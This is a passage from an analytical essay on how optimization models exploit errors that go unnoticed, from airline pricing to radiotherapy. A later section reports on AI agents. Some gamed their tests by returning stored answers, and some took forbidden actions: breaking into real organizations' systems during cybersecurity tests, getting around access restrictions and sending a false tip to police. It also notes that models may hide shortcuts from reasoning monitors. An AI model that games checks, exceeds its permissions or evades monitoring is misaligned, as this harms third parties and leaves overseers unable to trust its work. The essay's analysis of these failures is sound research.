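Another approach is a choice model, which estimates the probability that a passenger picks each ticket on offer, but this model can also be wrong. In *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026), a learning system assisted by a choice model beat a comparison system when the model was right, but did worse in all three tests where simulated customers followed a different kind of model. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) describes a method that sets the value of each seat directly from data. In simulations, the method lost a little revenue when the usual forecast was nearly perfect and gained much more when demand was far higher than expected.

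Belobaba said in 2008 that many airlines had yet to adopt these repairs. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025), which deals with Air France, still presents the spiral as a reason to replace the classical models.

Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, obtained the internal data and pricing code of a large US airline, covering nearly 300,000 flights. The code had hardly changed in 25 years. According to a database summary of the version published in 2024, the pricing method was Expected Marginal Seat Revenue, Belobaba's extension of Littlewood's rule. The airline's analysts thought this method set prices too low, so they deliberately inflated their demand forecasts. The forecasts exceeded actual sales by nearly 25% well before departure, by 8% close to it and by 15% on average.

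These forecasts would score poorly on an accuracy check. Yet Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated that changing only the amount of inflation would not have been profitable. A manager who rewarded accurate forecasts could therefore have made the airline's pricing worse. The low prices had several causes, including a failure to allow for passengers switching between flights, so this isn't a clean case of the spiral. The inflation also only partly corrected the low prices. By the department's own demand models, 38% of flights still had prices so low that raising them would have increased revenue.

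Defenders of the argument from operations research can point out that these analysts noticed a problem and compensated for it. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) makes a similar point about stock control. The same spiral occurs if a shop that has run out of goods treats its sales as the whole of demand, but the paper calls its own simulated collapse unrealistic because any inventory manager would step in. However, a manager would first have to suspect that the forecast is too low, and the recorded sales give no reason to suspect it.

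### How much revenue airlines lost

Most estimates of the loss come from simulation. In Eijken's simulation, with 100 seats and a mixture of passengers, revenue fell by 7% in fewer than five flights under the forecast that fell fastest. Belobaba reports that revenue fell by up to 45% when simulated airlines dropped their fare restrictions but kept the old software.

Only part of the 45% is due to the spiral. In the six-fare example from Fiig and colleagues, an airline whose restrictions keep passengers in separate groups can earn about $81,400. Without restrictions, the most it can earn is $46,100, however good its software. If it leaves every fare open, it sells all 100 seats at $200 and earns $20,000, and only this drop from $46,100 is due to bad booking limits.

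The simulated gains from repairing the system vary just as widely. Fiig and colleagues found that hybrid forecasting raised revenue by 16% for an airline without competitors or fare restrictions, and that adding fare adjustment brought the total gain to 34.5%. The share of seats filled fell from 85% to 74%, so an airline that judged its software by how full its planes were would have rejected the improvement. With a competitor, the total gain was 20%. Belobaba reports a 3.86% gain for a package that also included better control of connecting flights, and *Fair adjustment strategies for airline revenue management and reservation systems* reports gains of 0.8% to 1.3% for fare adjustment with standard forecasting. All these gains come from the same simulator, so the range reflects different assumptions about fares, competitors and methods.

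Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that ideal pricing would bring a real airline 14% more revenue than the prices they observed. That gap reflects every simplification in the airline's system, so it can't show how much revenue is lost to the spiral alone. The estimate also depends on their own estimate of demand and applies only to routes simple enough to compute.

The loss is hard to measure directly because nobody sees what a flight would have earned under different limits. *Assessing the Impact* (Laage, Frejinger and colleagues, 2021) notes that a better system may add only 1% to 3% to revenue. Airlines often judge a trial against the previous year or a similar route, and ordinary variation in that baseline can exceed the gain. Using data from Air Canada, Laage and colleagues predicted, to within about 1%, what revenue would have been without a change, which is accurate enough to detect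 effects of around 2%. They found few field experiments in the industry, and *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) still describes evidence from its own live airline trial of add-on pricing as rare. Although the mechanism of the spiral is well established, there seems to be no published field measurement of what it cost any airline.

### When the error raises prices

The spiral lost the airlines money, while their passengers got cheaper tickets. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) describes a similar loop that harms customers. Several firms each estimate demand from their own prices and sales, ignoring their competitors, and then set the price that looks most profitable. If the firms' prices happen to rise together, each loses few customers, because its competitors have become more expensive too. Customers then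 look less sensitive to price than they are, so each firm charges more than it would if it accounted for its rivals.

Baek and colleagues prove that the firms end up charging more than the competitive price if they start with sufficiently similar prices on the same side of it. In a limiting case, firms that start below the competitive price finish at the monopoly price without communicating. Simulations based on Boston's rental housing market also produced prices above the competitive level. Because these firms profit from their error, they have less reason to look for it than an airline in a downward spiral, whose revenue is falling.

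## What the published record of operations research leaves out

American Airlines won the best-known prize in operations research in 1991 for its work on yield management, which includes setting booking limits of the kind Littlewood proposed. Researchers first simulated the spiral-down effect ten years later, for a conference. The prize may have been well deserved, since ticket restrictions then still kept most business travellers away from the cheap fares. But the award went to a project its owners were proud of, and other work revealed the weakness.

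Radiotherapy has a similar history. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center won the same prize in 2007 for using operations research in cancer treatment. Between 2001 and 2011, nearly one in five hospital plans failed the head and neck phantom audit. Nothing suggests that Sloan Kettering's plans were faulty, but a reader of the prize papers alone would not learn about the failed audits.

### How a project wins the Edelman Award

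INFORMS now runs the Franz Edelman Award, a prize that dates from 1972. In *Franz Edelman Award for Achievement in Advanced Analytics*, INFORMS says the prize is meant to find and reward outstanding examples of the field in practice, and puts the combined benefits of all finalists' projects above $419 billion.

INFORMS's *2021 Edelman Award Ceremony* (2021) describes how the award's finalists are chosen. More than two dozen organizations often enter, each with a summary of a project that had significant, verifiable and quantifiable results. A committee chooses semifinalists and sends verifiers to check their claims. The verifiers talk to the project team, the system's users and the client's managers, then report to the committee, which picks six finalists. Experienced coaches help the finalists improve their papers and presentations. Lustig, Pekgün and Chari's *Introduction* (2026) to the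 2025 finalists' papers adds that support from the client's executives is important.

These checks make it hard to invent a saving, because the client's own managers would have to go along with it. The checks are much less likely to uncover a plausible-looking error, because the verifiers get their information from the people who would have noticed the error if anyone had. If those people missed it, they will all confirm the result in good faith.

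Failed projects can't win because the award is for work that an organization has put into practice with good results, which excludes much of the field's output. *A Survey of Management Science Implementation Problems* cites an estimate that only about 40% of projects are fully implemented. An abandoned plan does no damage, so the other 60% don't represent hidden harm. But some of them presumably contained model errors that people noticed, and those errors are rarely the subject of prize papers either.

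In the 2021 ceremony book, Jeffrey Alden of General Motors lists reasons valuable projects don't compete, including confidentiality, inadequate documentation and managers who don't support an entry. Alden was writing about successes, and a company has even less reason to document a failure and release the details.

Alden also added up the benefits reported in 289 finalists' papers and got a total of more than $336 billion by 2020. Some of the rules were cautious, such as counting only one year of any benefit that ran to tens of billions of dollars. But the total includes up to two years of benefits that the finalists were still expecting, and the rules make no deduction for benefits that later fell short. Some of the benefits can't be checked. Alden credits a project on epidemics with saving 6,000 lives a year, worth $12 billion. This estimate assumes that an epidemic happens once every 200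 years, reaches 5% of Americans and, without better preparation, kills a tenth of those it reaches.

The 2025 finalists offered evidence of very different quality. USA Cycling used optimization to help choose the riders for its women's pursuit team, their order and the timing of their turns at the front. It aimed for about 4 minutes 5 seconds at the Paris Olympics, and the team won gold in 4:04.306. The clock measured the result independently of the model, so an error that made a bad line-up look fast would probably have shown up in the race time. The team was also eight seconds faster than the year before, but the project worked on the riders' aerodynamics as well, and nobody knows whether another line-up would have been even faster. Lufthansa reported savings of 12 million euros a year from software that reorganizes flights after a disruption. Calculating such a figure requires an estimate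 of what the same disruptions would have cost without the software.

### Savings calculated with the model that chose the plan

Before a company carries out a new plan, the only estimate of its cost comes from the model. The reported saving is often based on that same estimate. The workshop's model understated the labour for a bench, so it predicted that switching from tables to benches would raise profit by $400 a week, when the switch actually lowered profit. An analyst who checked the prediction by running the new plan through the same model would have got the same $400.

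The optimizer's curse produces this bias even without a typing error. Even if the cost estimate for every plan is right on average, the predicted saving is on average at least as large as the best possible plan could deliver, and the chosen plan usually delivers less. Smith and Winkler cite a 1974 note on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects, so people in finance had noticed something similar much earlier.

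*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines how often researchers still report gains this way. ("Winner's curse" is an older name for the same effect.) Bastani and colleagues searched *Management Science*, the journal that had published the paper on the optimizer's curse, for articles from 2015 to 2024 and got 875 results. They used a language model to select 111 from their titles and abstracts, then read those in full and kept the 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement.

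In 53 of the 55, the improvement was a model's estimate of what would have happened. Thirty-five of these used exactly the same model that had chosen the decision, and the rest used a refitted model of the same type. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the gain, and none of the intervals allowed for the effect of optimizing. Many of the papers offered no defence of the method. Others pointed to checks that sound reassuring:

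| Check | Papers, of 53 | Why a false gain can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts new data accurately | 25 | The new data come from the old way of deciding, and the optimizer favours other choices |
| The result is stable when the data are resampled | 19 | Each refitted model can repeat the same error |
| Predicted rates match observed rates | 7 | They match on average, and the optimizer seeks out the exceptions |
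| One part of the data chooses the plan and another judges it | 4 | Two models of the same type can share a bias |

The search favoured papers that report a gain in the abstract, so 53 out of 55 is not the rate for operations research as a whole. That figure also does not show that the gains were false.

### How an accurate model can promise an imaginary gain

Bastani and colleagues prove with two small examples that passing these checks doesn't rule out a large false gain. In the first, the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose, peaks just below the maximum dose and then drops to zero. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to data from evenly spread doses. If the peak is at 99% of the maximum dose, the line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. The optimizer chooses the maximum dose, where the line predicts 99.5% of the best possible benefit but the patient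 gets none. More data would not help, because the line would stay the same.

Such a cliff is unlikely in practice, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. But they argue that realistic models have many variables instead of one, which gives an optimizer far more places to find an error.

The second example involves sending refugees to one of two towns. Suppose that language skill improves a refugee's prospects by the same amount in both, so it makes no difference who goes where. In the past, nearly everyone went to the second town, so the data can't show whether skill helps in both towns or only in the second. Ridge regression, a common statistical method that keeps all the estimated effects small, splits the effect equally between these two explanations. The model therefore implies that skilled refugees do better in the second town and unskilled ones in the first. The optimizer assigns them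 accordingly and reports a gain of about a fifth of the effect of skill. A model fitted to completely separate data splits the effect in the same way, so it appears to confirm the gain.

To see whether this matters at a realistic scale, the researchers built a simulation of refugee resettlement in the United States. Agencies in several countries have used software to place thousands of refugees, and published studies had estimated that it would raise employment by 22% to 75%. In the simulation, each refugee's chance of finding work is

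½ × (a score for the refugee) + ½ × (a score for the city).

If every city fills its places, total expected employment is half the sum of the refugees' scores plus half the sum of the scores attached to the places. Swapping two refugees changes neither sum, so every assignment gives the same total.

The researchers fitted prediction models to 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign another 1,000 among 43 cities and repeated the exercise 250 times. The method from one of the published studies predicted a gain in employment of around 60%. All three types of model they tried predicted gains that did not exist. Judging the assignments with models fitted to resampled data removed most of the false gain for one type of model, reduced it for another and did not help with the third.

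Inverse probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate. It uses only the refugees whom chance had already sent to the city that the new assignment would choose, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. With 43 cities of equal size, this would leave about 23 of the 1,000 refugees, far too few for a precise estimate. The analyst must therefore choose between a precise figure that is too high and an unbiased one that is nearly useless, and the precise figure probably appears in more abstracts.

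Bastani and colleagues note that the simulation does not show that the real software fails. They also report that the group behind one of the published studies has begun estimating the gains without a model, with promising early results. The false gain in the simulation harms no one, because every assignment is equally good, but it would enter the literature as a success. Model errors of this kind are therefore missing from the record of failures and are also counted as achievements.

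Peer review is a weak protection, even for a calculation that anyone can repeat. The 2006 paper on the optimizer's curse reported wrong simulation figures, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. The error could be detected from the figures themselves. The three simulated options had true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. Changing the sign of Δ only swaps two of the options, so the average overestimate must be the same for Δ and −Δ, and its graph against Δ must be level at Δ = 0. The corrected figures fit this, falling only from 0.85 to 0.84 when Δ rises from 0 to 0.2. In the original table, the figure fell to 0.66 over the same range. The mistake was an ordinary one in a paper about trusting estimates too much, and neither Smith and Winkler nor the journal caught it before publication.

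### Researchers who asked about failures

The Netherlands Society of Operations Research marked its 25th anniversary with a book that required its contributors to admit failures. Tilanus (1983), in *Failures and successes of quantitative methods in management*, explains how the editors collected the cases. They telephoned 413 people, including 98% of the society's personal members, and asked each for one project that had failed and one that had succeeded. A project counted as a failure if it cost more than it brought in. Two hundred people expressed interest, 70 promised a paper and 36 delivered one. The 36 papers described 58 cases, some of which were single projects with both good and bad sides. Tilanus, de Gans and Lenstra (1986) edited an English edition, *Quantitative methods in management*.

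Some people dropped out because they couldn't find a failure or their employer wouldn't let them write about one, and a few because they couldn't find a success. Tilanus admits that confidentiality, the need for an interesting story and the authors' wish to promote themselves affected the selection. Contributors had to supply equal numbers of failures and successes, so the book can't show how common failure is.

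Tilanus then counted the reasons the authors gave. Of 79 reasons for failure, the most frequent was a mismatch between the model and the problem, with 15 mentions. Poor data and excessive complexity had seven each. Project mismanagement and trying to do too much at a time came up once each. Tilanus took this as a sign that the analysts, who were judging their own work, preferred not to blame themselves.

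The 15 mismatches partly support the argument from operations research, because they suggest that practitioners notice more faulty models than they publish. They also show how little readers would have learned from the journals without a special request. But an author could write only about a failure they knew of. An author whose model predicted good savings would have offered the plan as the success, even if it contained an unnoticed error. Savings or profits accounted for 13 of the 87 reasons for success, and Tilanus did not check how anyone had calculated them.

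Postal surveys reach more people but have the same limitation. Tilanus lists five with response rates between 24% and 37%. *Preliminary Findings of a Survey of OR Society Membership* (Carter, 1987) reports replies from 42% of the members of Britain's Operational Research Society to questions about modelling. If 35% of people reply and a tenth of those report a serious mistake, the share of all recipients with one to report could be anything from 3.5% to 68.5%. A later survey, conducted by the International Federation of Operational Research Societies in 2009, covered the use of the field's tools, its areas of application and the barriers to its uptake, according to Ranyard, Fildes and Hu. Even if everyone replied, a questionnaire could collect only the errors that people know about.

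Surveys of validation are more useful here because they concern the chance of finding an error rather than the errors already found. Validation means checking that a model represents reality well enough for its purpose. In the 1980s, researchers compared expected with actual validation and found that analysts did little of it, at least for systems that support operations management. *A survey of contingency factors affecting the validation* (2000) reports that most decision support systems still lacked careful validation and that this had led to serious errors in some cases. It attributes much of the problem to the lack of a practical validation method.

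Those serious errors are again the ones somebody discovered. Skipping validation mainly makes plausible-looking errors less likely to be found, because people notice conspicuous ones without a formal check.

### What firms can see in their costs

Defenders of the argument can cite customers' behavior instead of these surveys. Companies have paid for optimization for decades, they watch their costs closely, and they would have stopped if the plans had been bad. A company's accounts, unlike a prize paper, don't depend on the model's predictions.

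This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that optimization does more harm than good, but it is much weaker evidence that exploited errors are rare. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year, an optimized plan cuts that to $94 million, and a correct model would have cut it to $92 million. The company is right to renew the software because it saved $6 million, but its accounts don't show the further $2 million it could have saved. Continued payment shows only that errors cost less than optimization saves. Some defenders may mean no more than this by "manageable", and if so, the reply largely succeeds for losses that fall on the company itself.

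When a model saves only a small percentage, the savings can hide sizeable losses from errors in the model. WM, a North American waste company and another of the 2025 Edelman finalists, reported that better routes for its industrial trucks improved efficiency by 1.24% in a year, worth $11 million. Those figures imply a base of nearly $890 million. If an error in the model had wasted 0.3% of that, or about $2.7million a year, the improvement without the error would have been 1.54%. Nobody at WM would have had a reason to expect 1.54%, and a comparison with the previous year also reflects changes in fuel, traffic and demand. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems* makes the general point that events outside a model's scope disturb its effects and may partly obscure them.

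A company could become suspicious if it compared the actual saving with the one the model predicted. But models tend to overestimate savings, so a moderate shortfall is normal, and it has many possible explanations. The reasons for failure that Tilanus collected include resistance to change, reorganizations and too little user involvement, and a manager can blame any of these without examining the model. Even a known fault may not end the payments. The US airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied ran nearly the same pricing code for 25 years, although its analysts believed the code set prices too low.

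The reply also holds only where the organization that pays for the plan is harmed by its errors. An airline loses revenue when its booking limits are wrong, but an error in a hospital's radiation plan injures the patient. A resettlement agency can record whether a refugee has a job 90 days after arrival, but only in the city where it sent that person. If the refugee would have found work more easily in another city, the refugee bears the loss, and neither the refugee nor the agency finds out.

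## AI agents: failures found only by later checking

AI researchers have kept lists of systems that exploited errors in their goals. The lists grew as people noticed odd behavior and told others about it. Since 2025, researchers have also re-examined work that had already passed its checks. Most of that work is code written by AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision.

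### Lists of specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted. Their everyday example is a student who gets good homework marks by copying another student's answers.

Krakovna had started a public list of such cases in 2018, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which merges several earlier collections. It includes learning systems that exploit the rule that scores their behaviour and simulated evolution that exploits its measure of fitness. Krakovna limited the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

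That rule makes sense for a teaching resource, but it deliberately excludes dull cases. The workshop's plan for 80 benches would not qualify, because it is just a worse plan than making tables. The list also has no denominator, since nobody counted the systems that behaved well or the ones whose exploits passed for mediocre work. The exploits it includes are mostly ones that were easy to notice. The list is evidence that AI systems exploit errors in their goals, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do it or what a typical exploit looks like.

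### Code that passed its tests

The dull cases are easier to find in software, because anyone can run old code again. SWE-bench is a set of tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the project's code, and writes a patch, a change meant to fix the bug. To pass, the patch must satisfy tests that the agent doesn't see. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version, has 500 tasks that software engineers screened for fairness.

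SWE-bench uses tests that a project's own developers wrote to check one particular fix, and it normally runs only the test files they changed along with that fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined 877 passing patches from three tools. When they ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

They then had a language model write new tests to check whether each patch behaved differently from the human fix, and 260 did. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected a sample of 77. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not settle the other 51. They estimated from this sample that about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong. If all 51 unsettled patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%.

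One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates whenever a certain setting was off. The patch skipped the check when the setting was off. This stopped the false rejections, but the library now accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates. Like Dantzig's limit on bouillon cubes, the patch addressed the reported symptom.

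*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 11,041 accepted patches from 30 leading agents using stronger tests, which a language model wrote in two steps. First, the model wrote tests for lines of code that were relevant to the fix but that the existing tests never ran. Then it produced wrong patches that still passed and wrote more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the accepted patches (19.8%), and the top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the original test tried only text passwords, and 25 patches that passed it failed when the password was a number.

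New tests can also be faulty. Yu and colleagues checked theirs by hand and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required details specific to the human fix. They arrived at the figure of 2,184 after correcting those tests. Dropping the 53 tasks altogether would have reduced the count to 1,683, or 15%.

UTBoost, an earlier tool for strengthening tests, had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. The known error rate rose twentyfold only because the later check was more thorough.

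METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, would accept patches written by AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not be accepted.

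| Check on accepted patches | Patches | Wrong or unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 1% |
| All of the project's own tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 7.8% |
| The same, plus comparison with the human fix and inspection of a sample (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | about 11% (estimate) |
| Stronger tests (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Review by maintainers (METR) | 265 | about half |

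METR's figure is not an error rate, because maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments. All the patches in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

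Auditors' findings also depend on which tasks they pick. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct patches. Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it can miss tests that are too lenient, because a task whose tests accept incorrect patches is less likely to be in the sample.

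OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which was an early sign that models had seen some of the solutions in training. The same advantage would have been harder to notice on ordinary tasks, where a pass would have looked like skill.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review done mostly by AI agents did so in 4.1%. The harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. On a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, the stronger tests that Yu and colleagues wrote lowered success rates by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

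### Plain mistakes and exploited gaps

Most of the wrong patches seem to be plain mistakes. Yu and colleagues examined 100 patches that their tests had rejected and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. The rest were mostly small slips, such as handling the wrong type of data. An agent that can't see the tests can't tailor a patch to a particular gap in them. Yu and colleagues suspect that training models to pass tests encourages shallow fixes, but they didn't test this.

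Gaps in the tests matter more when the agent can see the tests and revise its code until it passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks of this kind, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system. The visible tests check each required feature alone, and the hidden tests check the features in combination. The specification given to the agent states that people will use the features together, so a sound program should pass both sets. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones because its parts worked separately but did not share information.

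Zhao and colleagues use the gap between the two scores to measure reward hacking, the usual term for raising a score without doing the intended job. *Countdown-Code* (2026) takes the narrower view that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, since an honest attempt can have the same result. Zhao and colleagues partly agree. They found that deliberate exploits were rare, and they don't count the database program as one.

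However, a model error can be exploited without any intention, as when a solver picks the plan for 80 benches. The visible tests serve as a model of what the customer wants, and that model leaves out combinations of features. If a bad program is chosen over a good one because this omission makes it look better, the error fits the definition.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the machine. It first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that just returned stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search software ranked candidates by their visible score, so it selected the second program.

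In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) had a person review every suspicious solution to separate mistakes from exploits. They gave 154 hard programming problems to agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and let the agents see most of the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the three agents submitted stored answers four times in 435 attempts. On the nine problems with faulty tests, such as those that accepted just one of several correct answers, they did so nine times in 27. An agent has little chance of passing a faulty test honestly, so the exploits were concentrated where the test writers had made a mistake.

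For the problems whose tests were sound, Anthropic's agent also produced 30 heuristic solutions, which work for many of the test cases but don't solve the problem in general. Six passed the visible tests, and the hidden tests caught three of those. Only two solutions with stored answers passed the visible tests for these problems, and the hidden tests caught both. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with visibility bias, since the blatant cases were easier to catch than the ones that resemble real work.

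Better models may reduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, and Gabor and colleagues saw reward hacking decline over successive Anthropic models. But the gaps in SpecBench were larger for larger programs, and Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder problems. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) also warned that a model penalized for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning may stop mentioning them but keep taking them, which would make them harder to detect.

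### Anthropic's searches of past activity

Outside benchmarks, companies usually have no hidden tests to run, but they can search their records of what their models did. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic began such a search in the summer of 2026 in response to an incident at OpenAI. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its model Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. The earliest was from April, and Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July.

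Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how such failures could go unnoticed until later checking. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. Anyone who read the record of a run believing it was a simulation could have mistaken an attack on a real server for part of the exercise.

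The first search also missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August because it was gathering records to share with METR, an outside organization. One of them was a fourth break-in, from January, which was the oldest of the four and had gone unnoticed for more than six months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

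That is considerable evidence against there being many undetected serious break-ins. Finding the four known cases again is limited evidence that the method works, since a search that catches each case half the time would find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what those cases looked like when it ran the search. Because the reviewer was itself Claude, it could share blind spots with the models it reviewed, much as two prediction models of the same type can share a bias.

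The search did not rule out milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes some from the company's tests and its everyday use of Claude. In one group of cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and in two more, it got around restrictions on what it could access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

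Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which was a police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

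The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little damage. In a sense it was noticed at once, but the spam label didn't show who had sent it or why. The police learned the cause only when Anthropic told them, which it could do because it keeps detailed records of what its models do and had begun to look through them.

### What the ratios mean for operations research

The audits of code make it possible to estimate a detection probability. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, which makes 15,000 attempts. The original tests rejected 3,959 of them, and the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues rejected another 2,184. The original tests therefore caught 64% of the 6,143 failures now known. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI's audit suggests that some of the 3,959 rejected patches were correct, and because the stronger tests must miss some errors too. (Any correct patches that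 the stronger tests still reject would push it the other way.)

This percentage doesn't apply directly to production plans or feed recipes, because a wrong patch is usually the agent's own mistake, whereas a solver makes few mistakes of its own and the error lies in the model that people gave it. A faulty set of tests is a closer counterpart to a faulty model. In 251 of the 500 tasks, the stronger tests rejected at least one patch that the original tests had accepted. By that measure, half of the test sets had a gap that mattered in practice, although competent developers had written them and engineers had screened the tasks. This comparison is still loose, because the developers wanted to check a single fix, while an analyst tries to describe a whole problem.

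The audits were also possible only because software projects keep thorough records. Yu and colleagues had the original code, a human fix to compare against and a cheap way to rerun each patch. They spent about five dollars on each task whose tests they strengthened. A company that carried out a production plan ten years ago has probably not kept the model, and nobody wrote down a correct version.

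The contrast between UTBoost and the later tests is more useful for operations research, because it doesn't depend on how often agents make mistakes. Someone who knew only UTBoost's result could reasonably have concluded that 99% of the accepted patches were sound. A small number of known errors is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for more. People check most optimized plans only by asking whether the result seems sensible.

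Defenders of the argument can still claim that unrecorded cases are no worse than recorded ones. So far this has held for Claude. Anthropic's later searches found one more break-in of the same kind and some milder incidents, but nothing worse. This evidence comes from one company, which judged the severity itself. It also concerns actions that leave a trace in a log, whereas a planning model with a wrong coefficient leaves no comparable trace.

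## What the cases share and how far they weaken the argument

Dantzig's menus are the only case so far that fits the sceptics' picture of an absurd answer followed by a quick repair. In the other cases the results looked ordinary, and people found the error by comparing them with something outside the model, such as a dose meter or a second set of tests.

| Case | The error | Did the result look odd? | What revealed it | How long that took | Documented harm |
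|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dantzig's menus | Vinegar counted as solid food; no limit on salt | Yes | Reading the menu and tasting the broth | A day or less | A mouthful of brine |
| Animal feed | Ingredients treated as constant | No | Prior knowledge that ingredients vary; laboratory tests | Feed makers knew from the start | None measured |
| NETLIB programs | Uncertain figures treated as exact | No | Changing the data by 0.01% | Half a century after the first linear programs | None; no known user of the plans |
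| Radiotherapy plans | Inaccurate dose models | No | Dose meters inside a phantom | Unknown for most hospitals | Wrong doses to phantoms; no injury traced to them |
| Airline booking limits | Full-fare demand treated as independent of cheap seats | Not at first | Simulation, then theory | 29 years after Littlewood's rule, which worked tolerably at first | Losses in simulations; no field measurement |
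| AI-written patches | Tests that miss some faults | No | Stronger tests | Months or longer | None; the patches were benchmark answers |

The dead chicks are missing from the table because nobody has linked their diets to a solver.

The table can't show how common plausible-looking errors are, because it lists fields where somebody looked for them. Averaging the failure rates wouldn't help either, because cases such as feed recipes and radiation plans have too little in common. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, declined to combine error rates even across 33 studies of software patches and their tests, because the studies sampled different patches and used different rules for calling one wrong.

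### Errors that exist and errors that did harm

The evidence that these errors exist is much better than the evidence that they hurt anyone. Radiotherapy comes closest to showing harm, because hospitals use the same dose models for phantoms and for patients. *Photon beam modeling variations predict errors in IMRT dosimetry audits* (Glenn, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 337 phantom irradiations from 2017 to 2019. Thirty-one failed the audit, and 57 had at least one measurement off by more than 5%, yet the hospitals reported that all 337 plans had passed their own checks before treatment. In two cases the paper examined closely, the dose was wrong by about 7% and 5% throughout the target, although at least 96% of the points in each hospital's own check had passed.

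Glenn and colleagues also cite research on how wrong doses affect patients. In one study of head and neck cancer, departures from a trial's prescribed treatment lowered two-year survival or tumour control by 20%. Pooled results from other trials linked such departures to a 75% higher risk of treatment failure and death. These figures show that the dose matters, but they don't measure the harm from the errors in the audits. The departures may have been much larger than 7%, and a hospital that departs from the prescribed treatment may give worse care in other ways.

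The software clearly exploited the error in Dantzig's menus and the airline's booking limits, but this is much less clear in the NETLIB programs, the radiotherapy plans and the AI-written patches. So the table contains no documented case in which a solver exploited a plausible-looking error that then did serious harm. Sceptics can fairly stress this gap, but its significance depends on how likely anyone was to find such a case if one existed.

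### Two histories with the same number of recorded errors

Let q be the share of exploited errors that are conspicuous. Let d₁ be the detection probability for conspicuous errors and d₀ the detection probability for plausible-looking ones. The share that people catch is

q·d₁ + (1 − q)·d₀.

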